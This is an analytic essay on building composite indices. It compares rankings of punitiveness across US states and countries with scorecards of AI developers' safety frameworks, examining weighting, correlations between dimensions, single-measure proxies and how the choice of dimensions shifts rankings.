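| Incarceration | 15 | 2.53 | 2.73 | 1.3% |
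| Punishing "immorality" | 5 | 3.80 | 1.00 | 4.0% |
| Conditions of confinement | 7 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 2.9% |
| Juvenile justice | 6 | 2.83 | 0.83 | 3.3% |
| Overall | 44 | 2.72 | 1.14 | |

Neither Florida nor Maine is at the same extreme on every measure. Florida's prison conditions are among the better in the country. Maine has no death penalty and treats young offenders leniently, but it is among the ten harshest states for incarceration because it keeps prisoners for a long time.

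Kutateladze had no figure for Florida's arrests for public drunkenness, so he estimated a score of 4 from its other arrest variables. With a score of 2, Florida would have ranked just behind South Carolina.

### How he weighted the groups

Kutateladze describes the overall score as the mean of all 44 variables, but in his final table he averages the five group means. Each group therefore gets 20% of the weight, and a variable in a small group counts for more than one in a large group, as in SaferAI's index. Arrests for gambling, in the "immorality" group, count three times as much as the number of people in prison, in the incarceration group. If all 44 variables counted equally, incarceration would have 34% of the total weight and "immorality" 11%.

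Recalculating the index with 44 equal weights changes both ends of the ranking. Mississippi becomes the harshest state, with 118 points out of a possible 176 to Florida's 117, and Rhode Island becomes the mildest. Maine moves from mildest to fifth mildest because its long sentences now count for more. The one-point gap between Mississippi and Florida means little, but Maine's move is harder to dismiss. Kutateladze's *Is America Really So Punitive?* (2010), the book version of the dissertation, still ranks Florida harshest and Maine mildest.

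The final table also contains a copying error. It gives Montana 2.60 for punishing "immorality" and Missouri 0.60, but the table for that group of variables has these scores reversed. The scores on the separate variables support the group table, since Montana, for example, makes no arrests for public drunkenness. Montana is the only one of Kutateladze's ten harshest states outside the South, and with the correct score it moves to about the middle of the ranking.

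### How his results compare with other scales

Kutateladze compared Gordon's lists of the toughest states with his own ranking. His twenty harshest states include seven of her ten toughest on custody and eight of her ten toughest on symbolic punishment. The three missing from the custody list are New Jersey, Alaska and the District of Columbia, though he didn't score the District. Her parole policy list hardly matches his ranking, since four of its ten states (Maine, Alaska, Minnesota and Vermont) are among his ten mildest. Alaska, the only jurisdiction on all three of her lists, is the seventh mildest in his index.

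The match on custody is less reassuring than it looks, because only Texas is in the top ten on both Gordon's custody factor and Kutateladze's incarceration group. Her factor ought to resemble that group more than it resembles his overall score. The most likely reason for the small overlap is that her factor mainly reflects how many people a state has in custody, while ten of his fifteen incarceration variables concern sentence length. Kutateladze suggests that policy changes over two decades, different variables and different definitions could all explain the discrepancies, but he doesn't try to separate their effects.

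Kutateladze also rebuilt the ranking with criteria that the criminologist Michael Tonry had used to portray the United States as the most punitive country in the West. He had data for five of Tonry's six criteria: the incarceration rate, the death penalty, three-strikes laws, life without parole and the average severity of sentences. Only four states kept their places in the new ranking, in which Montana was the harshest and Minnesota the mildest. Kutateladze takes the difference as evidence that an index needs many variables. The comparison shows that the choice of variables affects the ranking, but it doesn't establish which choice is better.

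### Whether the five groups go together

Kutateladze calculated the Pearson correlations between the five groups. These correlations use the states' scores rather than their ranks.

| | Incarceration | Punishing "immorality" | Conditions of confinement | Juvenile justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political and symbolic punishment | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Incarceration | | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
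| Punishing "immorality" | | | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Conditions of confinement | | | | −0.06 |

The average is 0.20. He seems to have used the swapped scores for Montana and Missouri here too. With the correct scores, the correlation of "immorality" with incarceration falls to about zero, its correlation with political punishment falls to 0.55, and its correlation with juvenile justice rises to 0.35.

So knowing how long a state keeps people in prison hardly helps to predict how it treats prisoners or children. Kutateladze gives two answers, in tension with each other, to whether it then makes sense to add the groups together. He says that a scale of this kind normally assumes all its items measure the same thing, and that he assumed this too. But after finding the low correlations, he compares punitiveness to readiness for college. A student can be excellent at mathematics and have a poor vocabulary,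 and a college still adds the two scores because both matter.

### Symptoms and components

His two answers correspond to two kinds of measurement. In the first, which methodologists call reflective measurement, the variables are symptoms of something that nobody can observe directly. Fever and cough, for example, tend to occur together when flu causes both. On this reading, each state has an underlying punitive attitude that shows in its sentences, prisons and juvenile courts.

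In the second kind of measurement, which methodologists call formative, the variables are components that add up to the thing being measured. A household's monthly spending, for example, is the sum of its rent, food, travel and other expenses. Some families pay a high rent and hardly travel, but rent belongs in the total even if it correlates poorly with the other expenses.

Only symptoms have to correlate. If one factor lies behind all the variables and the unexplained parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between any two variables is the product of their loadings:

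r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

Two good symptoms with loadings of 0.8 should therefore have a correlation of 0.64. Kutateladze's groups fall well short of that. We can use the same formula to work backwards from his correlations, with Montana and Missouri corrected, to the loadings. For political and symbolic punishment, the square of the loading is its correlation with "immorality" multiplied by its correlation with juvenile justice, divided by the correlation between those two:

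λ² = (0.55 × 0.42) / 0.35 = 0.66

This gives political and symbolic punishment a loading of 0.81. Dividing its correlations with the other groups by 0.81 gives loadings of about 0.68 for "immorality", 0.52 for juvenile justice, 0.26 for incarceration and 0.22 for conditions of confinement. A common way to turn loadings into weights is to divide each one by the share of variation that the factor leaves unexplained, 1 − λ². Political and symbolic punishment would then get about half of the total weight, "immorality" about a quarter, juvenile justice about 15%, and incarceration and conditions of confinement about 5% each.

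These figures are rough because they cover so few states, but they show that if correlations set the weights, an index of punitiveness would almost ignore how long people spend in prison and how the state treats them there. That might be right if the aim were to detect an attitude, but it would be absurd if the aim were to measure how harshly a state punishes people.

If the groups are components, there is no statistical reason to drop any of them and no statistical basis for choosing their weights. Household spending can be added up because rent and food are both in dollars, but punishment has no common unit, so someone has to decide how many overcrowded cells are equivalent to an execution. Kutateladze's comparison with college tests doesn't quite fit, because a college can check its weights against the grades students later earn, while researchers have no later result that would show how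 punitive a state had really been.

The two readings also differ on what happens if a measure is missing. Leaving out one of several symptoms makes the measurement less precise, while leaving out a component changes what the index measures. Chayet (2011), reviewing the book in *Book Review*, praises the construction of the index but points out that it has few measures of community sanctions, the punishments people serve outside prison. Her criticism is more serious if the measures are read as components.

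### Whether the dimensions have the same causes

Researchers can also compare what drives each dimension of punitiveness. In *Explaining Dimensions of State-Level Punitiveness in the United States* (2015), Neill Harris, Yusuf and Morris tested social and economic explanations drawn from theories of social control and racial threat. They found that the effects varied by dimension, and infer that states make criminal justice decisions differently depending on the policy area.

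A single attitude could still produce uneven effects, because a cause that works through it should have a larger effect on measures that reflect it closely than on those that reflect it loosely. But the order of the effects should then be the same for every cause, and in Kutateladze's data it isn't. A state's share of evangelical Protestants correlates at 0.61 with political and symbolic punishment and at 0.28 with punishing "immorality", while its population size correlates with them at 0.17 and 0.52. These correlations aren't adjusted for other differences between states, so they don't establish causes. Still, together with the findings of Neill Harris and colleagues, they make a single underlying attitude less plausible.

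### Which reading fits SaferAI's dimensions

SaferAI's four dimensions could all result from how seriously a company takes severe risks. A company that takes them seriously would presumably look for more dangers, set clearer thresholds, protect its models better and give someone the authority to stop a release. The March 2026 scores seem to support this at first, since the average correlation between the dimensions is 0.60, three times the figure for the states.

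| Dimensions | All twelve developers | Without Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and risk analysis | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Risk treatment and risk governance | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Risk identification and risk treatment | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Risk analysis and risk treatment | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Risk identification and risk governance | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Risk analysis and risk governance | 0.38 | 0.12 |

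Much of the agreement comes from two companies that score well on almost everything. Among the other ten developers, scores for identifying risks are almost unrelated to scores for treatment or governance. xAI and Meta, for example, both score well above the median for identification but below it for treatment and governance.

A single factor doesn't fit the full set of twelve well either. If it did, we could split the four dimensions into two pairs in any way, and the product of the two pairs' correlations would be the same. Pairing identification with analysis and treatment with governance gives 0.67, while the other two pairings give 0.21 and 0.26. The dimensions look more like two pairs, one about describing risks and one about acting on them.

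Even this is tentative, because chance can change a correlation a lot when there are only twelve cases. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.38 runs from about −0.25 to 0.78. The scoring may also have increased the agreement, because one researcher scored the first three dimensions and could have let their impression of a company on one dimension influence its scores on the others. Twelve developers are too few for a reliable factor analysis of 65 indicators.

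The components reading fits the design of the index better, because each part of the risk-management scheme behind SaferAI's indicators has a separate function. Finding a danger, for example, doesn't protect anyone unless the company also acts on it. SaferAI's peer ceiling, which combines the best existing provisions, also makes sense only for components, since copying a competitor's audit clause makes a framework stricter but wouldn't make the company more serious. Similarly, if California requires every large developer to describe its internal governance, the description is still part of the framework, but it is weaker evidence of the company's attitude.

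The objection to this reading is that it leaves the weights without support, since no correlation can show that 25% for each dimension is too much or too little. It also makes the total harder to interpret. Meta and Google DeepMind are one point apart overall, but Meta is six points ahead on risk analysis and seven behind on risk treatment, so the near-tie depends on how those two dimensions are weighted against each other. An index builder who doesn't want to choose those weights could rank each dimension separately, as Gordon did. OpenAI would then lead on risk identification and risk analysis, and Anthropic on risk treatment and risk governance.

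## When a single measure misleads about overall strictness

Kutateladze used 44 variables to rank the American states. Most researchers use only the imprisonment rate, which is the number of prisoners per 100,000 residents. This is reasonable if states with many prisoners also tend to be strict in other ways. Frost (2004) checked this against American prison records in her doctoral dissertation, *The Problem of Punitiveness*, and found that some states with very few prisoners are among the harshest by other measures. She returned to the subject in a 2008 article, "The Mismeasure of Punishment". Similar shortcuts for judging safety frameworks, such as looking only for a promise to stop development, can mislead for similar reasons.

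### What an imprisonment rate combines

The number of people in prison depends on how many enter and how long each one stays. Suppose a state sends two people to prison every month and each stays for two months. Its prison population will settle at four. If the state doubles either the number of admissions or the length of stay, the population will rise to eight, although longer stays take more time to have their full effect. (Frost writes that the population would quadruple, but her own worked table goes from four to eight.)

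Admissions rise with crime, so Frost uses a measure she calls imprisonment risk. It is the number of people whom courts send to prison for more than a year, divided by the number of arrests for serious crimes and drug offences. When admissions and stays are steady, the imprisonment rate is roughly a product of three terms:

prisoners per resident = arrests per resident × imprisonment risk × time served

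The first term mostly reflects crime and policing. The other two reflect how a state punishes the people it arrests, and a state can be harsh on one and lenient on the other. If one state sends 10% of the people it arrests to prison for four years, and another sends 20% to prison for two years, they will have the same number of prisoners per arrest.

### Low imprisonment rates and opposite policies

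Frost calculated imprisonment risk and average time served, each for 36 states, in 2000. The table shows six of these states. The last column is the product of the two measures, which is the average prison time per arrest.

| | Prisoners per 100,000 residents (rank of 50) | Prison admissions per 100 arrests (rank of 36) | Average months served (rank of 36) | Months in prison per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
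| Maine | 129 (49th) | 6.6 (34th) | 49.6 (2nd) | 3.3 |
| North Dakota | 158 (47th) | 19.6 (2nd) | 18.0 (34th) | 3.5 |
| Minnesota | 128 (50th) | 8.2 (32nd) | 18.2 (33rd) | 1.5 |
| Missouri | 494 (11th) | 14.6 (8th) | 16.7 (36th) | 2.4 |
| Oklahoma | 685 (4th) | 18.7 (3rd) | 39.5 (6th) | 7.4 |
| Louisiana | 801 (1st) | 9.7 (25th) | 26.6 (21st) | 2.6 |

Maine and North Dakota both look lenient by their imprisonment rates. But an arrest in North Dakota was three times as likely to lead to prison as one in Maine, while prisoners in Maine stayed almost three times as long. These differences nearly cancelled out, so an arrest led to about the same prison time on average in both states. Frost tentatively suggests that Maine may be trying to keep a few offenders off the streets, while North Dakota may be trying to deter many.

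Frost repeated the analysis for each type of offence and found that Maine also keeps property and drug offenders for unusually long periods, so its long terms don't simply reflect reserving prison for violent offenders. North Dakota's figures are less trustworthy. They show 104 prison admissions for violent offences per 100 arrests, which can't be right if each admission follows from one of those arrests. The admissions and arrests come from separate data systems that evidently don't match. North Dakota's figures for property and drug offences are more plausible and still high, at 13 admissions per 100 arrests compared with an average of 8.

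Across the states with data, the imprisonment rate has a rank correlation of 0.29 with imprisonment risk and 0.28 with time served. The correlation between risk and time served is −0.18. Frost also classed states as unusually harsh or lenient if they were more than one standard deviation from the average. Oklahoma was the only state unusually harsh on all three measures, and Minnesota was the only one unusually lenient on all three.

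Louisiana shows that Frost's measures are incomplete too. An arrest there led to less prison time than one in Maine, yet Louisiana had six times as many prisoners per resident. Its reported crime rate was only twice as high, so crime can't explain most of the gap. Frost suggests that Louisiana's prisons may have been full, which would have limited new admissions. Her measure of imprisonment risk also leaves out people who return to prison for breaking parole, and her measure of time served covers only people released that year, so it leaves out anyone who will die in prison.

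Another way to estimate time served is to divide the number of prisoners by the number of admissions. For Michigan this gives 75 months, while people released there in 2000 had served 37. The two methods produce rankings with a correlation of only 0.43. A researcher who replaces the imprisonment rate with a more precise measure therefore still has to choose between proxies.

### Dividing by crime

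The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Punishment Rate Measures Prison Use Relative to Crime* (2016) defines the punishment rate as the size of the prison population relative to the frequency and severity of reported crime. By this measure, every American state became more punitive between 1983 and 2013, and the country's punitiveness rose more than the imprisonment rate indicates. The punishment rate can rise faster than the imprisonment rate when crime falls while prisons stay full.

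Frost's tables can be used for a rough version of the same calculation, without the adjustment for severity. Dividing each state's imprisonment rate in 2000 by its reported crime rate in 1999 puts Mississippi first. South Dakota rises from 28th to 6th because its reported crime rate was so low. Florida, the harshest state in Kutateladze's index, falls from 14th to 37th because its reported crime rate was the highest.

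Adjusting for crime can also make a place look milder. Frost describes a 1988 study in which James Lynch compared the United States with England, Canada and West Germany. Once he made the crimes more comparable and allowed for how often people committed them, the very large differences in imprisonment shrank considerably and in some cases disappeared.

The punishment rate still combines the chance of going to prison with the time served, so it can't distinguish a policy like Maine's from one like North Dakota's. It also falls when the police solve fewer crimes, because fewer people go to prison per crime. The state then looks more lenient even though its courts haven't changed.

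### Three rankings of three countries

Imprisonment rates cover only part of a penal system. *Reconceptualizing Penality* (Hamilton, 2014) ranked Ireland, Scotland and New Zealand by their imprisonment rates in 2006 and by two broader tests. One is a list of measures that Michael Tonry proposed in 2007, mostly about sentencing, detention and defendants' rights. The other is Hamilton's own set of 34 variables, which adds policing, prison conditions and controls on people after release. She scored each variable 10, 20 or 30, averaged the scores within seven groups, and then averaged the groups.

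| | Prisoners per 100,000 residents | Tonry's measures | Hamilton's 34 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 75 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Scotland | 140 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| New Zealand | 183 | 14.7 | 16.7 |

Ireland is the mildest by imprisonment rate, the harshest on Tonry's measures and the second harshest on Hamilton's. Hamilton attributes the difference between the last two rankings to Tonry's measures leaving out policing and the treatment of former prisoners. New Zealand scores high on both, while Ireland scores fairly low.

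Some of the reversal has a different cause, which is that Hamilton was studying whether countries had become more punitive, so her scores reflect change since 1976 as well as the position in 2006. Ireland's imprisonment rate was by far the lowest of the three, but it had risen by 132%, and she gave Ireland 30 for imprisonment and the other two 20. If she had given Ireland 10 for its low current rate, it would have tied with New Zealand on Tonry's measures but still come second on Hamilton's.

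Hamilton acknowledges that harsh and lenient policies cancel out as she adds more of them to the broader test. All three countries end up within two points of each other on a scale from 10 to 30. New Zealand's total combines a score of 22 for controls after release with 12.5 for juvenile justice. A country with moderate policies throughout could get the same total, so Hamilton recommends looking at the groups of policies separately as well.

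### Measuring laws instead of prisoners

A researcher can also score a country's criminal law instead of its use of prison. In *Conceptualizing and measuring “punitiveness” in contemporary advanced democracies*, Pfeffer (2024) built an index from the criminal codes of 26 countries. It has three components: whether the law favours punishment over rehabilitation, how harsh its penalties are, and whether those penalties fail to match the severity of the crime or the offender's intent. Pfeffer warns against using imprisonment rates alone to infer what a state intends.

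The doctoral thesis *Varieties of punitiveness* treats punitiveness as separate from both crime and imprisonment, which lets researchers ask whether harsher laws lead to fuller prisons. They couldn't ask this if they defined punitiveness as the imprisonment rate, because the definition would already contain the answer.

An index of laws does not measure whether officials use them. Ireland restricted the right to silence in 1984 and 1996, for example, but Hamilton found that prosecutors did not rely on the restrictions during the period she studied. SaferAI's index has the same weakness because it scores developers' commitments rather than their conduct.

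### Having a framework and promising to pause

The simplest proxy for strictness is whether a developer has published a framework. This separates the twelve developers in SaferAI's table from companies that have published nothing, but it can't rank the twelve, whose overall scores range from 8% to 34%. It will become even less informative as laws like California's make frameworks compulsory.

A promise to stop development looks more revealing, since keeping it could cost a company its place in the market. SaferAI scores each framework on whether the developer would halt if it couldn't achieve the required protection. Stelling and colleagues give the highest score, 50%, to four developers:

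- OpenAI promises to halt development at its "Critical" thresholds but doesn't say whether it would withdraw a model that is already in use.
- Anthropic, in version 2.2 of its policy, promises to pause training of more capable models. Its language about models already in use is weaker.
- Meta promises to stop, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.
- xAI says that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

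The other eight score 25% or less. The four with the best promises average 26% overall, and the other eight average about 16%. The promise makes up only 3.25% of the overall score and can directly account for at most 1.6 points of that gap, so it is somewhat informative about the rest of a framework.

But this measure is a crude guide to overall strictness. It puts xAI, eighth overall and last on risk treatment, level with Anthropic and ahead of G42, which is third overall. The same 50% score also covers very different promises. Meta's is firm but narrow, while xAI's uses the word "may", which leaves the company free to do nothing.

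How much a promise to pause constrains a company depends on other parts of its framework. The company needs a threshold that a dangerous model would cross, tests that would detect the crossing, a standard for judging whether its safeguards are adequate, and someone willing to act. Exceptions can also weaken the promise. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Stelling and colleagues cite researchers who fear that such clauses will let standards fall across the industry, since each company can point to the laxest competitor. They also give the Frontier Model Forum's defence that a developer with fixed thresholds could lose ground to competitors that proceed with weaker safeguards.

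Commitments to pause also changed quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. By July, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. They may therefore judge a retreat more severely than others would.

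If SaferAI had cut Anthropic's score for this promise from 50% to zero and changed nothing else, Anthropic's total would have fallen from about 34.3% to 32.6%, just below OpenAI's 33.3%. Ranking frameworks by the promise alone would have moved Anthropic from joint first to the bottom. The Institute's reviewers, who read the whole new version, still graded it highest.

A company that withdraws a promise may be more candid than one that leaves it in place. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published its reasons for withdrawing its promise at length. A competitor that doesn't intend to pause could leave its own promise to do so in place and look stricter as a result.

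### Governance as a stand-in for the whole

A reader could instead look at one whole dimension. Risk governance is attractive because committees, audits and reporting lines are easier to check than predictions about dangerous capabilities. Its rank correlation with SaferAI's overall score is about 0.68, which seems fairly good.

However, governance makes up a quarter of the overall score, so part of this is governance correlating with itself. The effect can be large. If all four dimensions had the same spread, σ, and were completely unrelated, the covariance of any one of them with their average would be σ²/4, and the standard deviation of the average would be σ/2. The ordinary correlation between the two would be:

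r = (σ²/4) / (σ × σ/2) = 0.5

Because the total includes every dimension, one that held no information about the other three could still seem a moderately good guide to the total. A fairer test is to compare each dimension with the average of the other three.

| Dimension | Rank correlation with the overall score | Rank correlation with the other three dimensions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 0.79 | 0.62 |
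| Risk analysis and evaluation | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Risk treatment | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Risk governance | 0.68 | 0.50 |

These correlations use the rounded scores in the March 2026 table and the average of the four dimensions as the overall score. Every dimension has a lower correlation on the fairer test. Governance has the lowest, perhaps partly because a different researcher scored it. With only twelve developers, the differences between the four dimensions could easily be due to chance.

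A correlation of 0.50 means governance often puts two developers in the wrong order. Two of the 66 pairs of developers tie on the other three dimensions. Governance reverses 20 of the remaining 64, or nearly a third, while a coin toss would reverse about half. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the correlation falls to about 0.2.

A developer's governance rank can be a poor proxy for its overall rank. Google DeepMind is fifth overall but tenth on governance. An earlier version of its framework named three internal councils that would oversee decisions, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so Stelling and colleagues lowered its score for advice and challenge. Its score for risk treatment is still above the median. Meta is fourth overall but ninth on governance. NVIDIA and Naver rank higher on governance than overall, with NVIDIA fifth instead of ninth and Naver seventh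 instead of eleventh.

### When one measure is enough

Frost thinks the imprisonment rate serves well enough for studying the overall growth of imprisonment, because it captures the combined effect of many policies. It suits other questions less well. To find out whether a law requiring violent offenders to serve most of their sentences has worked, a researcher should measure how long those offenders serve. Likewise, an insurer that wants to know whether outsiders will audit a developer can read the audit clause and ignore the other 64 indicators.

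A single measure also takes much less work. SaferAI's researchers made 780 separate judgements, while checking one clause in each framework takes twelve. Fewer judgements leave less room for error, and readers can more easily dispute each one.

The imprisonment rate is also easier to compare between places. Nearly every government counts its prisoners, whereas the meaning of an arrest varies between countries. Even within the United States, Frost had to leave 14 states out of her ranking by imprisonment risk because they lacked usable data. The imprisonment rate covers all fifty states, although a few include people in local jails and so look harsher than they are.

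Using governance as a proxy for overall strictness gives the same ranking as an index with 100% of the weight on governance. Nobody has to decide whether an audit is worth more than a threshold, but few people would defend that weighting if someone proposed it openly.

Even the imprisonment rate involves a judgement of this kind, because it counts one person's two years in prison the same as two people's one year each. Frost cites the criminologist William Spelman, who argues that a two-year term is worse than a one-year term but not twice as bad. If he is right, North Dakota's many short terms add up to more punishment than Maine's few long ones, even when the total time is the same.

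A proxy can answer a question broader than what it measures only if it agrees with the things it leaves out. It has to agree with them among the cases the researcher wants to tell apart, because a few extreme cases can produce a high correlation on their own. Other influences on the proxy must also be similar across those cases, or the researcher has to adjust for them, as Pew does for crime.

Those being measured should also have little to gain from changing the proxy alone. A state can't easily alter its imprisonment rate without changing what happens to offenders, but a company can quickly add a sentence about pausing to its framework without changing what it does. If investors or regulators begin to look for that sentence, more companies will include it.

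Governance scores can be used to identify the leading group in SaferAI's table, because Anthropic, G42 and OpenAI have the three highest scores both on governance and overall. They would be a poor way to find the weakest frameworks, though. Meta, Google DeepMind, Magic and Cohere have the four lowest governance scores, but Meta and Google DeepMind are in the top five overall.

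## How the choice of dimensions changes the ranking

Ranking frameworks by governance alone gives the other three dimensions a weight of zero. Every index likewise gives zero weight to whatever its builder decided not to measure. Changing the weights can't undo this, because the formula has no term for a missing dimension.

SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch all score Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Of these five, all three rank Anthropic first and xAI last, and SaferAI and the Institute disagree only on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind.

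### Why the indices disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

In SaferAI's March 2026 scores, Meta leads Google DeepMind by 21% to 20%. In AI Lab Watch's (2025) scores from July 2025, Google DeepMind leads Meta by 21% to 5%. (Stelling and colleagues cite a version that gives Google DeepMind 20%.) AI Lab Watch scores what companies do to make AI safer, and none of its seven categories is about the safety framework.

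| AI Lab Watch category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Contribution to the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Preventing scheming by AI systems | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
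| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Total | 100% | 21% | 5% | 16.4 |

About 70% of the gap comes from risk assessment and research. Risk assessment here mostly means testing models for dangerous capabilities, and research means publishing safety work and helping outside researchers. A company can do a lot of both without committing to either in its framework.

Google DeepMind also scores higher than Meta in every category (a case of dominance), so no choice of weights for these seven categories could put Meta ahead. The same is true of the Institute's six dimensions in July 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, calls its scores and weights "largely judgment calls", and in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he describes it as mostly a collection of information. Of those judgments, only the ones about scores can affect the order of Google DeepMind and Meta.

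In SaferAI's table, Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point on risk identification, six on risk analysis and four on governance, and trails by seven on risk treatment. Meta's advantage comes largely from its account of the risks. Its framework describes specific threats, such as an AI system breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help, and lists the capabilities that would make each one possible. Stelling and colleagues give it 41% for risk modelling, the highest score. Meta also gets 50% for its qualitative capability thresholds, which have several levels, while Google DeepMind gets 25% because it mostly uses a single level. Google DeepMind does better on protections, scoring 40% for safeguards against misuse, and it covers more kinds of risk.

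Stelling and colleagues point out that other assessments also credit model cards (also called system cards) and research. They left model cards out partly because the cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company, which makes consistent scoring difficult.

They add that Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary wording, citing the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary" as an example. But Google DeepMind received 75% for the sentence containing that phrase, on the indicator for monitoring whether safeguards still work. That was the highest score of any company, and Meta got 50%, so the wording can't have lowered Google DeepMind's rank on that indicator.

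Governance scores made more difference to the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table that applies SaferAI's criteria to five companies, gave Google DeepMind 16% and Meta 15% for governance in July 2025. By March 2026 Google DeepMind's governance score had fallen to 11%, after it removed its named councils from its framework. With the earlier governance score, Google DeepMind's total would have been 21.5%, compared with 21.3% for Meta. The two companies are therefore nearly tied in SaferAI's ranking, while the other two indices show a clear lead.

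### Disagreement over the frameworks themselves

Scope is not the whole explanation, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers have never preferred Meta when grading only the frameworks. The grades are in its *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and the two later editions.

| Edition | Frameworks: Google DeepMind | Frameworks: Meta | Overall: Google DeepMind | Overall: Meta |
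|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | D- | F | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| July 2025 | D+ | D+ | 1.76 | 1.06 |
| December 2025 | C+ | D+ | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| July 2026 | C | C- | 2.01 | 1.32 |

The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's report is the closest in date to SaferAI's paper, and it places Google DeepMind a full letter grade ahead. It praised Meta for having the only thresholds based on outcomes, but criticised the company for setting the trigger for mitigation too high. SaferAI's checklists don't account for how high a threshold is, so even two assessments of the same documents can differ in scope.

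The Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators here, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation, but their disagreement over Meta can't come from using different indicators. It could still come from the reviewers' own weights or from what they know about the companies' conduct. The Institute and AI Lab Watch aren't fully independent either, because the Institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research, one of the areas where Google DeepMind is furthest ahead.

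### Dropping one dimension at a time

A simple test of scope is to remove each of SaferAI's dimensions in turn and average the other three. Anthropic's score without risk governance, for example, is (26 + 21 + 41) / 3 = 29.3. The effect on any developer follows from a short formula:

change in score = (C − s) / 3

Here C is the developer's score on all four dimensions and s is its score on the one removed. A developer gains if the removed dimension was one of its weak points and loses if it was one of its strengths. The table gives the results, with ranks in brackets, calculated from the rounded scores in the March 2026 version.

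| Developer | All four | Without risk identification | Without risk analysis | Without risk treatment | Without risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3 (1) | 37.0 (1) | 38.7 (1) | 32.0 (1) | 29.3 (2) |
| OpenAI | 33.3 (2) | 33.7 (2) | 35.0 (2) | 31.7 (2) | 32.7 (1) |
| G42 | 24.3 (3) | 26.7 (3) | 26.3 (3) | 24.3 (3) | 19.7 (5) |
| Meta | 21.3 (4) | 20.7 (5) | 19.3 (6) | 21.7 (4) | 23.3 (3=) |
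| Google DeepMind | 20.3 (5) | 19.7 (7) | 20.0 (4) | 18.0 (6) | 23.3 (3=) |
| Microsoft | 18.0 (6=) | 21.7 (4) | 19.7 (5) | 14.7 (9) | 16.0 (7=) |
| Amazon | 18.0 (6=) | 20.3 (6) | 18.7 (7) | 16.3 (7) | 16.7 (6) |
| xAI | 16.0 (8) | 14.0 (9) | 14.3 (9) | 19.7 (5) | 16.0 (7=) |
| NVIDIA | 15.5 (9) | 16.0 (8) | 17.0 (8) | 16.0 (8) | 13.0 (9) |
| Magic | 11.0 (10) | 10.7 (10=) | 10.0 (11) | 12.0 (10) | 11.3 (10) |
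| Naver | 9.8 (11) | 10.7 (10=) | 10.7 (10) | 10.3 (11) | 7.3 (12) |
| Cohere | 7.8 (12) | 8.0 (12) | 8.7 (12) | 6.3 (12) | 8.0 (11) |

Gaps of less than a point could disappear or reverse with unrounded scores, but several of the changes are larger. Without governance, OpenAI passes Anthropic by more than three points, G42 falls from third to fifth, and Meta and Google DeepMind tie. Without risk treatment, xAI rises from eighth to fifth, although its framework contains almost nothing about how it protects its models. An index without risk treatment would mostly reward developers for describing dangers well.

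Microsoft's rank varies the most, from fourth to ninth. It has the third-highest score for risk treatment and one of the three lowest for risk identification, so its rank depends heavily on which of these the index includes. Anthropic and OpenAI are always the top two, though, and Magic, Naver and Cohere are always the bottom three.

Each of the four reduced rankings has a Spearman correlation of between 0.94 and 0.96 with the full one. Some of this agreement is automatic, because each reduced ranking shares three dimensions with the full one and the developers at the top and bottom hardly move. A correlation of 0.95 is little help in determining which company leads or whether Microsoft is ahead of Meta.

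The letter grades in the Institute's July 2026 edition allow a rougher version of the same test. Each letter stands for a narrow range of scores, so one can calculate the highest and lowest average a company could have without a given dimension. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta remain the top four, in that order, whichever dimension is removed.

Existential safety, perhaps the most contested of the six dimensions, hardly affects the ranking, because six of the nine companies get an F on it. A critic might suspect that it decides the ranking, since Axios notes that the Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Removing the current harms dimension has more effect lower in the ranking, where xAI, now seventh, would be roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

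### Counting the same thing twice

An index can also give something too much weight by measuring it more than once. If two indicators, with weights w₁ and w₂, always have the same score s, their contribution to the total is:

w₁s + w₂s = (w₁ + w₂)s

Two dimensions that measure the same thing act as one dimension with their combined weight. Suppose SaferAI added a fifth dimension, "accountability", that measured exactly what risk governance does, and weighted all five equally. Governance would carry 40% of the total instead of 25%, and each of the other three dimensions would carry 20%. Google DeepMind would fall from fifth to seventh, behind Microsoft and Amazon, although the index contained no new information.

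Exact duplicates are rare, but dimensions often overlap. The economists James Foster, Mark McGillivray and Suman Seth examined this overlap in *Composite Indices* (2013), using indices of human development, economic freedom and environmental performance. They linked how closely an index's components agree to how many of its comparisons keep the same result when the weights change. Close agreement makes a ranking more robust, but it also suggests that some components are redundant.

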